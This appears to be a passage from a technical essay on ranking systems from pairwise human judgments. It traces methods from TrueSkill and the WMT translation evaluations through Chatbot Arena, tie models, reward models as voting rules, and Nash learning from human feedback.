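where β measures how much a player's performance varies from game to game. Writing t for the winner's mean minus the loser's, and leaving out draws, the winner's mean rises by

(σ₁² / c) × N(t/c) / Φ(t/c)

N is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The loser's mean falls by the same expression with σ₂² in place of σ₁². The fraction N/Φ is small when the favorite wins and grows with the size of an upset. In Microsoft's default settings, both players start at a mean of 25 with a deviation of 8.33, and β is 4.17. After one game, the winner's mean is 29.2, the loser's is 20.8, and both deviations fall to 7.19.

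TrueSkill can also estimate the chance that two players would draw. Xbox Live used this estimate to find close matches, which are more fun. Close matches also measure players' skill better, for the same reason that Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses of similar quality.

### The dispute over translation rankings

Translation researchers needed to rank competing systems years before chatbot developers did. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) has held an annual competition since 2006, and its organizers have always treated human judgment as the final measure. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) describes the methods they tried. In the first two years, judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how much of the meaning it kept. The scores were inconsistent, each judge used the scale differently, and the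 judges disliked the task. From 2007, judges ranked several translations of the same sentence instead. Ranking five translations gives ten pairwise comparisons.

The organizers then had to turn thousands of comparisons into one order. Until 2011 they used the formula

score = (wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Ondřej Bojar and three co-authors criticized this scoring method in 2011, partly because counting ties as wins rewarded systems for resembling others. Hopkins and May (2013), in *Models of Translation Competitions*, illustrate the argument with two equally good systems, A and B. A comparison between them is equally likely to end in a win for A, a win for B, or a tie, so both score 2/3. If someone enters an exact copy of B as a third system, B always ties with its copy, so its score rises to 5/6 while A's stays at 2/3. Bojar's group proposed dropping ties and using wins / (wins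 + losses).

Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, objected that a system could still be at a disadvantage if it met strong opponents more often. In his example of four systems, A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats D. B meets A three times, while C meets A only once. B wins two of its five comparisons and C wins two of its four, so C ranks above B even though B always beats C. He argued that all these scores averaged over different sentences, opponents and judges.

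Lopez proposed choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. This problem, known as finding a minimum feedback arc set, is hard in general, but his program solved 25 WMT tasks from 2010 and 2011 in a few minutes. Over half the tasks contained preference cycles, so no ranking could agree with every pairwise majority. Across all the tasks, his rankings violated 396 judgments, while those of the three averaging formulas violated between 979 and 1,215. That comparison favors his method by construction, since his method minimizes violations. The 2011 English–Czech task is more telling, because one system beat every other system head to head but came third under both the official formula and Bojar's.

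Later that year, Koehn's *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns* tested the methods on simulated competitions in which the true ranking was known. Each of 15 systems had a true average quality, and individual translations varied around it. Koehn compared Bojar's formula and Lopez's method with a new one, Expected Wins, which averages a system's win rates against each opponent, so that facing one opponent more often than others doesn't skew the score. With 10,000 judgments, Bojar's formula misordered 13.2 percent of system pairs, Expected Wins 13.1 percent and Lopez's method 17.6 percent. Because the simulation gave every system a single quality number, it could not produce true cycles or test how the methods handle them.

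Koehn's estimates of sample size were probably more useful to the organizers. The 13,000 judgments they collected for French–English in 2012 were enough to separate about 70 percent of the system pairs at the usual level of statistical significance. Separating 80 percent would take about 40,000. To show the uncertainty in a ranking, he also introduced a method that ranks the systems on each of 1,000 random resamples of the judgments, discards each system's 25 best and 25 worst ranks, and groups systems whose remaining ranges overlap. WMT has published groups of tied systems since 2013.

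Hopkins and May, who had published *Tuning as Ranking* two years earlier, thought the argument was about the wrong thing. By 2012 the organizers were printing five different rankings for one task, with no way to tell which was best. A bare ranking is hard to evaluate even if the truth is known. Suppose one system is far better than three others that are nearly equal. Shuffling the three is a trivial mistake compared with putting one of them first, but a standard rank correlation can score the more serious mistake higher.

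They suggested judging each method by how well it predicts comparisons it has not seen, measured by perplexity. Perplexity is 3 for a model that treats win, loss and tie as equally likely, and lower for a model that predicts better. In their own model, each system has an average ability, each translation varies around it, and the judge perceives both translations with some random error. The judge declares a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold. This model predicted best on the 2010 and 2011 data. On the 2012 data, from which the organizers had removed human reference translations, simpler averages did about as well. Their model was also robust to careless judges. Trained on crowdsourced comparisons, where judges agreed 46.6 percent of the time, it came close to an averaging model trained on experts' comparisons, where judges agreed 65.8 percent of the time.

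Hopkins and May trace the model to Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, Luce, and the test theorist Georg Rasch. They compare a translation competition to an exam in which each student sets the other a question: produce a better translation than mine.

### TrueSkill at WMT

Translation researchers next borrowed TrueSkill, a rating system from video games. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) adapted it to the WMT data in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They switched off the part that gives recent matches more weight, because translation systems don't improve during a competition, and adjusted β to reduce the influence of the order of judgments.

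They also changed how the competition chose its matches. WMT had sampled pairs of systems uniformly, which used many judgments on contests with an obvious winner. Their procedure picks a system, such as the one with the most uncertain rating, and then picks an opponent with probability proportional to e^(−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two systems' means. With opponents at gaps of 0, 0.5 and 1, the probabilities are 51, 31 and 19 percent. Early comparisons were spread over all pairs, and most of the later ones were between neighbors in the ranking.

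The table gives the percentage of held-out judgments (better, worse or tied) that each method predicted correctly, averaged over ten language pairs.

| Training comparisons | Expected Wins | Hopkins and May | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46.5 | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| 1,600 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| 6,400 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 49.5 |

The differences are small, but there was little room for improvement. Even predicting the most common outcome for every pair of systems would have scored only 52.5, because the methods use only the identities of the competing systems, not the sentences. TrueSkill was also used to select its own training comparisons, while the other methods were trained on random ones, so the table does not separate the benefit of the rating formula from the benefit of better matches. On French–English, Sakaguchi and colleagues could divide the 13 systems into groups with 25,000 comparisons,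 whereas the official 2013 evaluation had used 80,000 and found eight groups.

WMT used this version of TrueSkill for its official rankings from 2014 to 2016. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that 150 annotator accounts logged more than 39 days of work and produced 32,499 rankings. These would normally have yielded about 325,000 pairwise comparisons, but the organizers got 569,287 by showing judges only distinct translations and applying each judgment to every system that had produced that translation.

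Otani, Nakazawa and colleagues (2016), in *IRT-based Aggregation Model of Crowdsourced Pairwise Comparisons for Evaluating Machine Translations*, tested a design that compares every system only with one fixed baseline, so a newly submitted system needs no comparisons with the others. The design worked almost as well as TrueSkill on Spanish–English when the baseline was an average system that won 35 percent of its comparisons and lost 35 percent. It worked badly with a baseline that lost 69 percent, because wins over a weak opponent give little information about which of two good systems is better.

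### Back to ratings, and back to comparisons

In 2017 WMT replaced pairwise ranking with direct assessment, in which a person scores one translation at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. To correct for lenient and harsh raters, WMT converts each person's scores to z-scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Kreutzer and colleagues found this kind of correction helpful in 2018.

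Graham's slides from that year's meeting, *Direct Assessment* (2016), made the case for the change. In a trial run alongside the official ranking, the two methods' results correlated at 0.920 to 0.997 for seven language pairs. Ranking took participants about eight hours per system, and Graham estimated that direct assessment would take about two and a half. Paid crowdworkers could also do all the judging of translations into English. Direct assessment's score out of 100 also indicates how far the best system is from a perfect translation, while comparisons show only which system is better.

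Bojar and Lopez's complaint about pairwise ranking later applied, in a new form, to z-scores. From 2019, judges on many language pairs scored whole documents, each translated by a single system, so one judge might score only some of the systems. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) shows how a translation's z-score then depends on the rest of its batch. A translation scored 50 has a z-score of 0 in a batch scored 25, 50, 50 and 75, but 0.39 in a batch scored 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch scored 25, 50, 75 and 100. Z-scoring therefore treats a judge who happened to get bad translations the same as a harsh judge. In Knowles's simulations on real WMT data, one very good or very bad system could change the order of the others.

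*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues at Google, 2025) later tested whether translation evaluation should return to comparison. Professional translators evaluated the same text in three ways. First, they marked and classified every error in one translation, which was the standard method by then. Second, they did the same with two translations side by side. Third, they only chose the better of two. The same three people judged each translation under all three methods. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

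| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Seeing two translations together helped most when the translators also had to mark errors. For Chinese to English, when both translations contained the same error, the translators marked it in the same place 68 percent of the time, up from 27 percent when they saw the translations separately. Asking only for a preference barely improved agreement for English to German, but it cost about a third less than marking errors and gave stable rankings of the systems. The study covered only pairs of systems of similar quality, which are the hardest to tell apart.

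### Chatbot Arena's change of method

Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a group led by students and faculty at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The first leaderboard, in May 2023, used Elo's online update to rank nine models from 4,700 votes, and the group's own model, Vicuna, came first.

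In December 2023 LMSYS replaced Elo's update with a Bradley–Terry fit to the whole voting history, which it said gives steadier ratings and better confidence intervals. It also reasoned that the order of votes should not matter, because a model's performance, unlike a player's, doesn't change over time. Sakaguchi and colleagues had turned off TrueSkill's extra weighting of recent matches for the same reason nine years earlier. A provider can still replace the model behind a commercial service, so Arena lists dated versions separately.

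The software converts each Bradley–Terry score to Elo points, so the new ratings still look like chess ratings. It also has to fix the zero point of the scale, which Arena did for a time by holding the open model Mixtral 8x7B at 1114.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, describes the platform when it had about 240,000 votes. The paper includes a rule that sends more votes to the pairs of models whose comparison is most uncertain, which serves the same purpose as TrueSkill's choice of matches at WMT. Its discussion of ranking systems cites statistical work on paired comparisons, including Rao and Kupper's tie model, and credits Askell and colleagues and Bai and colleagues with using Elo ratings for language models. It doesn't mention WMT, where researchers had spent several years studying how to rank language systems from human comparisons, how many judgments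 that takes and which pairs to compare. Chiang and colleagues may not have needed the translation papers, since the statistical methods were available elsewhere, but the online Elo ratings that the platform used in its first months had a flaw that those papers describe.

### What to do with a tie

The Bradley–Terry model allows only a win or a loss. Arena counts a tie, or a vote that both answers are bad, as half a win for each model, just as chess counts a draw. The resulting loss is the same as RankNet's with a target of 0.5. It is lowest when the two models' scores are equal, so every tie pulls their scores together.

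Statisticians had built ties into the model itself by 1970. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold h. In terms of scores, with σ the logistic function, their model is

P(A wins) = σ(a − b − h)

P(B wins) = σ(b − a − h)

and a tie takes up the remaining probability. Hopkins and May's translation model uses the same idea with normal distributions. Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970, in which a tie has a strength of its own, equal to a constant ν times the square root of the product of the two strengths. Each outcome's probability is its strength divided by the sum of all three.

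The table uses h = 0.693 and ν = 1 so that two equal items tie a third of the time.

| Lead of A over B | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | Rao and Kupper | 0.576 | 0.269 | 0.155 |
| 1 | Davidson | 0.507 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 2 | Rao and Kupper | 0.787 | 0.150 | 0.063 |
| 2 | Davidson | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

In both models, ties become rarer as the gap widens. In Davidson's model, the odds of A winning rather than B always equal the ratio of their strengths, whatever the value of ν. Luce had made this property an axiom. For a lead of 1, those odds are 2.72 to 1, compared with 3.7 to 1 in Rao and Kupper's model.

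Counting each tie as half a win compresses the rating scale. If votes follow Davidson's model with a lead of 1, A wins about half of them outright, and half of the ties bring its share to 0.660. A Bradley–Terry fit to that share gives a lead of 0.664, or 115 Elo points instead of 174. The models keep their order if all pairs are equally prone to ties. The order is less reliable when some pairs tie far more often than others, for instance because both models gave the same short correct answer.

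In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Siavash Ameli, Siyuan Zhuang and colleagues at Berkeley, including Arena founder Ion Stoica, extended the tie models of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson so that each pair of chatbots has its own tendency to tie. They computed this tendency from a few parameters per chatbot, which avoids needing a separate parameter for every pair. This fitted Arena's votes significantly better than a single tie parameter for all pairs. They also modeled the correlations between chatbots, which let them sort the chatbots into performance tiers. Arena still counts a tie as half a win for each chatbot, which is simpler and lets it use ordinary logistic regression.

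DPO also has no way to represent a tie, because its loss requires a preferred response and a rejected one. Developers usually discard tied pairs. Jinghong Chen, Bill Byrne and colleagues at the University of Cambridge (2024) replaced the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with Rao and Kupper's model and with Davidson's. On translation and summarization, adding tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO worse but did not hurt the two new versions. They also found that ties kept the trained model closer to the reference model. This happens because, when raters split evenly between two responses, an ideally trained DPO model keeps the reference model's ratio of their probabilities.

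### Position, length and style

A comparison can also depend on things other than the quality of the two items. In taste tests the first sample may have an advantage, and in chess White scores about 55 percent. Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1977 to allow for such order effects. In the simplest version

P(first item wins) = σ(a − b + p)

where p is the advantage of being first. With p at 0.2, the first of two equal items wins 55 percent of the time, which on the chess scale is a bonus of about 35 points. Arena shows the two models in random positions, so such a bonus should mostly cancel out.

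Randomizing cannot remove an advantage that comes from the answer itself. Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type, and some models use these more than others. In August 2024 Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang introduced style control, which adds terms for the difference between the two answers in length and in each kind of formatting. These terms have the same mathematical role as p, except that their size varies from vote to vote. They also resemble Springall's 1973 feature weights, but Arena also fits a separate score for each model.

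Suppose model A beats model B in 60 percent of votes, a lead of 70 points, but in only 50 percent of the votes where their answers are equally long and equally formatted. Style control would then rate them equal. On Arena's data, style control lowered models such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The correction can go too far, because a longer answer may contain more useful information, and a regression on votes can't separate that from padding. Arena nevertheless made style control the default view of its text leaderboard in 2025.

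### The Leaderboard Illusion

Formulas like these take the votes as given. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues at Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions questioned how Arena collected its votes. They analyzed about two million votes on 243 models and made two main complaints.

One criticism of Chatbot Arena was that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores and publish only the best. "The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. If 27 equally good versions have ratings with a random error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. Best-of-n sampling inflates scores in the same way, with a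 reward model in place of the voters. The paper also demonstrated the random error by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069.

The other complaint was about unequal sampling. Arena showed some companies' models to voters much more often than others, and it retired open models more readily. The researchers estimated that Google received 19.2 percent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. More votes narrow a model's confidence interval, but under the Bradley–Terry model they don't otherwise favor it, because the fit accounts for opponents' strength. If preferences contain cycles, however, a model's rating depends on which opponents it meets, and Lopez's old objection applies.

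Extra votes also give a company training data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The paper's widely repeated figure of a 112 percent gain comes from this result.

Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider. It said companies differed in how many versions they chose to submit. It pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the 112 percent does not directly measure votes on the site. It also argued that picking the best version gives users a better model, and that any luck in the early score fades as new votes arrive.

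The last argument is right about identical versions if the released model keeps collecting votes. A lucky gain of 20 points from 3,000 votes shrinks to about 2 after another 27,000. But most of the gain remains in the first days after a release, when the ranking gets the most attention. The argument also fails if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. Meta had done this weeks earlier, when an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on the leaderboard. The publicly downloadable version later entered at about 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was customized to suit human preferences, and updated its policy.

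The company behind the site, renamed Arena in January 2026, has published its ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank. The package fits Bradley–Terry scores, which users still call Elo scores, to all the votes at once. It has a version that includes style terms, and it calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of by resampling.

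## Preference cycles, voting theory and game-theoretic training

A reward model gives each response one score, so if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. People's preferences can instead form a cycle. For example, labelers might prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, B to C 70 percent of the time, and C to A 80 percent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

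### What a single score leaves out

Training on such choices still produces scores. If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 40 percent of its comparisons, and B and C each win 55 percent. The Bradley–Terry fit matches expected wins to actual wins, so it gives B and C the same score, 0.405 higher than A's.

| | Labelers' choices | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 40% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
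| C over A | 80% | 60% |

The fit ranks B above A, although most labelers prefer A. It is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If labelers preferred C to A 81 percent of the time instead of 80, C would have the highest score. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would then teach the language model to always give C, even though labelers prefer B to C 70 percent of the time.

The scores also depend on which responses the labelers saw. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proved that when both responses in each comparison are drawn from one model, the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against that model. The table applies this result to the cycle.

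| Share of A, B and C in the data | Highest score |
|---|---|
| One third each | B and C, level |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | C |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | A |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | B |
| One third, one half, one sixth | All three level |

If a developer keeps retraining the reward model on responses from the latest language model, a language model that mostly gives A could therefore learn to give C, then B, then A again.

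### A mixture that nothing beats

The last row of the table is a way out. A language model can give all three responses, with probabilities a, b and c. Its lead over an opponent is its win rate minus one half:

lead over A = −0.1b + 0.3c

lead over B = 0.1a − 0.2c

lead over C = −0.3a + 0.2b

The first lead is zero if b = 3c, and the second if a = 2c. If both hold, the third is also zero. Since the probabilities sum to 1, a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6. This mixture ties with A, B and C, so it also ties with any mixture of them.

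Each response's share of the mixture is proportional to the margin between the other two, so if labelers came to prefer C to A more strongly, the mixture would contain more B and, oddly, less C.

For any table of pairwise preferences, some mixture of the alternatives ties or beats every alternative. The proof treats the choice as a game in which two players each pick a mixture, and one player's lead is the other's deficit. In his minimax theorem of 1928, John von Neumann proved that the largest lead the first player can guarantee equals the smallest lead to which the second can hold the first. The players have the same options, so each can guarantee the same lead, which must be zero because their leads sum to zero.

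When one response beats every other head to head, the mixture consists of that response alone. Voting theorists call such a response a Condorcet winner, after the 18th-century French mathematician.

### One mixture under several names

Germain Kreweras proposed this mixture as a voting rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery because the ballots determine each candidate's probability and a random draw picks the winner. Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen described it again in 2010 as a voting system based on game theory. Few electorates would accept a random draw, but randomness is less of a problem for language models, which usually sample their responses at random.

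Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, reached the mixture by studying dueling bandits, a problem of learning from comparisons that the DPO paper also discusses. A search engine faces this problem when it interleaves two rankings of results and records which one gets the clicks. Most earlier work had assumed a Condorcet winner, but Dudík and colleagues dropped that assumption and aimed for the mixture, which they named the von Neumann winner.

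They called the idea new. Their references include a paper on voting methods from the journal *Social Choice and Welfare*, but neither Kreweras nor Fishburn. They defended their choice with a principle from voting theory, that adding copies of an option shouldn't change who wins. In the cycle, adding an exact copy of A to the comparisons gives C the highest average win rate, while adding a copy of C gives B the highest. With the von Neumann winner, adding a copy only splits the original's share between the copies.

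Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the mixture to language models in December 2023. They train a preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts which one people would choose. They then train the language model toward the Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, a policy that no other policy beats. Their paper cites von Neumann's 1928 theorem but not Kreweras, Fishburn or Dudík. It does cite the DPO paper, which mentions von Neumann winners, so Dudík and colleagues are indirect ancestors.

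A month later, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) connected these lines of work in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call the mixture a minimax winner, credit it to Kreweras and Fishburn among others, and note that it is also called a von Neumann winner. They are less careful when they say that reward models effectively pick the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others, because their formula adds up the sizes of the leads, which is a different rule. In the cycle, every response beats exactly one other, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, while the sum of the leads puts B and C ahead of A.

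Other researchers soon made the connection too. Kaufmann and colleagues treat the Nash equilibrium and the von Neumann winner as the same goal, and credit Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) with first considering it in RLHF. In 2025 Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues published *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, call the maximal lottery the foundation of Nash learning.

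### Reward models as a voting rule

Ordinary reward modeling is also a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, Bradley–Terry training orders responses by their average chance of beating the others. Apart from scale, this average is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 18th-century France. In a Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower.

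The proof assumes that developers sample pairs uniformly and that the network can represent any scores. The result then follows because the fitted scores make each response's expected wins equal its actual wins. Expected wins against the same opponents rise with the score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

In a chess tournament where everyone plays everyone else equally often, the theorem means only that Bradley–Terry strengths rank the players by total points. Koehn's Expected Wins, from the 2012 dispute over translation rankings, is also a Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014. Rajkumar and Agarwal showed that Bradley–Terry fitting and a form of Borda count both find the best ranking under a condition less strict than the Bradley–Terry model. The 2023 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues added an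 account of the effects of hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

Its example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of the raters come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of raters find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, and 20 percent find it worth +10. The average value is +1.2, but responses that include the information lose 80 percent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

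Nash training would not help these students, because it would also follow the preference of the 80 percent. Comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of average values. Bradley–Terry training recovers that order if the variation between raters is random and has the same distribution for every response.

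Borda count and the Nash mixture can also disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so it is the Condorcet winner, and Nash training would always produce it. Y wins 70 percent of its comparisons on average, so a reward model puts Y first.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats missing the Condorcet winner as a known failure of Borda count. Whether it is a failure in this case is arguable, since X is the last choice of 40 percent of the raters and Y is everyone's first or second choice. A clearer weakness is that raters can gain by lying. If the other 60 percent claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40 percent and X would come first.

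Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using Anthropic's dialogue data, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The hidden context was the rater's instructions, which the reward model isn't given. The researchers counted how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers.

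| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a distribution of scores, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of possible scores for each response and judges it by a score near the bottom. A helpful but harmful response has a wide range, so it is rated poorly. Using the low score matters because, when the same model judged responses by their average scores, it preferred the harmful answer 32.1 percent of the time.

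### How common cycles are

Swamy and colleagues cite psychological research, including a 1969 paper by Amos Tversky, as evidence that people's preferences form cycles. Munos and colleagues say this has long been debated. In 2011 the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed data of this kind and concluded that preferences that vary, but are consistent at any one moment, could explain most of it.

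A group of raters can produce a preference cycle even if each rater is consistent. If three raters rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. When all three margins are equal, two to one is the largest margin consistent raters can produce. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the percentages of consistent raters who hold each preference can't add up to more than 200. The percentages at the start of this section add up to 210, so at least a tenth of those raters would have to hold cyclic preferences themselves.

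Ordinary preference data can't show whether such cycles are common. Most datasets contain two responses to each prompt, and a cycle needs three. InstructGPT's labelers ranked more responses, but a ranking can't contain a cycle.

Comparisons between whole systems can show cycles, but small samples create false ones. If three systems are equally good, each pair's winner is a coin flip, and two of the eight possible results are cycles. This weakens the evidence from Lopez's translation tasks, more than half of which contained cycles. The summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues has the same problem. Their language-model judge preferred the RLHF model to a self-play model 51.1 percent of the time, the self-play model to an averaged model 51.2 percent, and the averaged model to the RLHF model 51.0 percent. Telling 51 percent from 50 takes about 10,000 comparisons per pair. Another model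 beat every rival, so the cycle didn't affect first place.

Systems can form a real preference cycle even when everyone ranks the responses the same way. In an example from Munos and colleagues, everyone prefers higher numbers. Each of three models picks from its own three numbers with equal probability. The first gives 2, 4 or 9, the second gives 1, 6 or 8, and the third gives 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. The best policy is still to give 9 every time.

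Dudík and colleagues measured cycles in web search, using simulated clicks on results from 136 ranking functions. Larger sets of rankers contained a Condorcet winner less often. Even so, in over a million samples the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five rankers, and it usually consisted of one or three.

Preference cycles have not been shown to cause serious harm in language models. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLHF chooses the Condorcet winner under conditions often met in practice. Hidden context is the stronger objection to a single score, because disagreement between raters is easy to observe and distorts the scores even without a cycle.

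### What game-theoretic training costs and gains

Swamy and colleagues found a simple way to train toward the mixture. Most earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which is often unstable. Because the game is symmetric, a single policy can play against itself. The system samples several outputs, compares them, and uses each output's win rate as its reward. In the idealized version, each round changes the model by

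new π(y) = π(y) × e^(η × win rate of y against π) / Z

where η is a step size and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the optimum under a KL penalty again, with the previous policy as the reference and a win rate in place of the reward model's score. The policy averaged over all rounds approaches the Nash mixture, but the latest policy may keep circling it.

Munos and colleagues wanted the latest model to converge, since storing many old language models takes a lot of memory. In their method, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the reference model, and a KL penalty with weight τ keeps the solution near the reference. They prove that the model approaches the solution of the penalized game, and that the KL divergence between the two is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the penalty changes the shares of A, B and C in the cycle from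 33, 50 and 17 percent to about 24, 48 and 28 percent.

A preference model takes more computation than a reward model because it compares responses instead of scoring each one by itself. It needs at least two responses to every prompt, and comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 evaluations, while scoring them individually takes eight. Group methods such as GRPO already sample several responses per prompt, so the extra sampling is less of a burden now than it was in 2023.

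Swamy and colleagues tested their method on small problems and simulated robots, not on language models. In cycles among three options, their method found the mixture almost exactly, whereas a policy trained on a reward model usually settled on a single option. When a true reward determined the preferences, their method learned at least as fast as the reward-model method, even though this setting should favor a reward model. When they flipped some of the preferences at random, their method matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors in the labels, and their method had no equivalent.

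The summarization results were mixed as well. The best version of Munos and colleagues' method beat their RLHF model in 59.8 percent of the judge's comparisons. Plain self-play won 48.9 percent, and a model trained only against the reference won 14.8 percent. Munos and colleagues warn that a fair comparison is difficult because one side used a preference model and the other a reward model, and because they had not tuned the settings for each method. They present the experiment as showing that the method works on a language model.

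### Several answers to one prompt

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have questioned whether the Nash equilibrium is the right target. Munos and colleagues argued that it reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a single best response. This is true when preferences form a cycle, but if 51 percent of users prefer X and 49 percent prefer Y, the equilibrium is to give X every time.

Cai and Zheng study the case where a user can ask for several answers and keep the best. In the 51–49 case, a Nash-trained model asked for nine answers would give X nine times, and 49 percent of users would still prefer Y. They propose a game with k + 1 players, in which each player writes one response and the user picks a favorite. If all the players use the same policy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1). At equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to another policy. A model that samples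 k responses from the equilibrium policy therefore wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any rival that gives one response. The guarantee is 50 percent for one response, as in Nash learning, 67 percent for two and 90 percent for nine. They prove that no method can guarantee more in general.

In 2025, Wu and co-authors published a different multiplayer game that rewards each player for its average win rate against the others. According to Cai and Zheng, it did better than Nash learning in experiments where the opponents were different models. When all the players are alike, the Nash policy is also an equilibrium of this game, so the game has the same lack of variety.

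## Who cites whom: how machine learning remembers and forgets

The table lists ten parts of preference training with the oldest known form of each. The landmark paper is the one that made the technique familiar to people who train language models. The intermediary is a work that the landmark paper cites and that leads back toward the older work.

| Technique | Oldest form found | Landmark paper | Intermediary | Oldest form named? |
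|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a reward from preferences, then optimizing it | Akrour and colleagues, early 2010s | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | None needed | Yes |
| Pairwise logistic loss | Zermelo, 1929 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | No |
| Loss on the best of four | Luce, 1959 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | No |
| Loss on whole rankings | Luce, 1959 | DPO, 2023 (appendix) | None needed | Yes, with Plackett |
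| KL penalty | Physics; in control theory, Kappen, 2005 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Jaques and colleagues, 2016 | No |
| Search-ranking loss on a language model | RankNet, 2005 | DPO, 2023 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020, through a textbook | No |
| Reward calculated from the optimal policy | Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010 | DPO, 2023 | None found | No |
| Log-ratio to a reference as a score | Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010 | DPO, 2023 | None found | No |
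| Ranking language systems by human comparisons | Translation competitions, from 2007 | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | None found | No |
| Mixture that no response beats | Kreweras, 1965 | Munos and colleagues, 2023 | None found | No |

In two of the ten cases, the landmark paper names the oldest form of the technique. In four others, its references lead back toward the older work, although for the pairwise loss they reach Bradley and Terry but not Zermelo.

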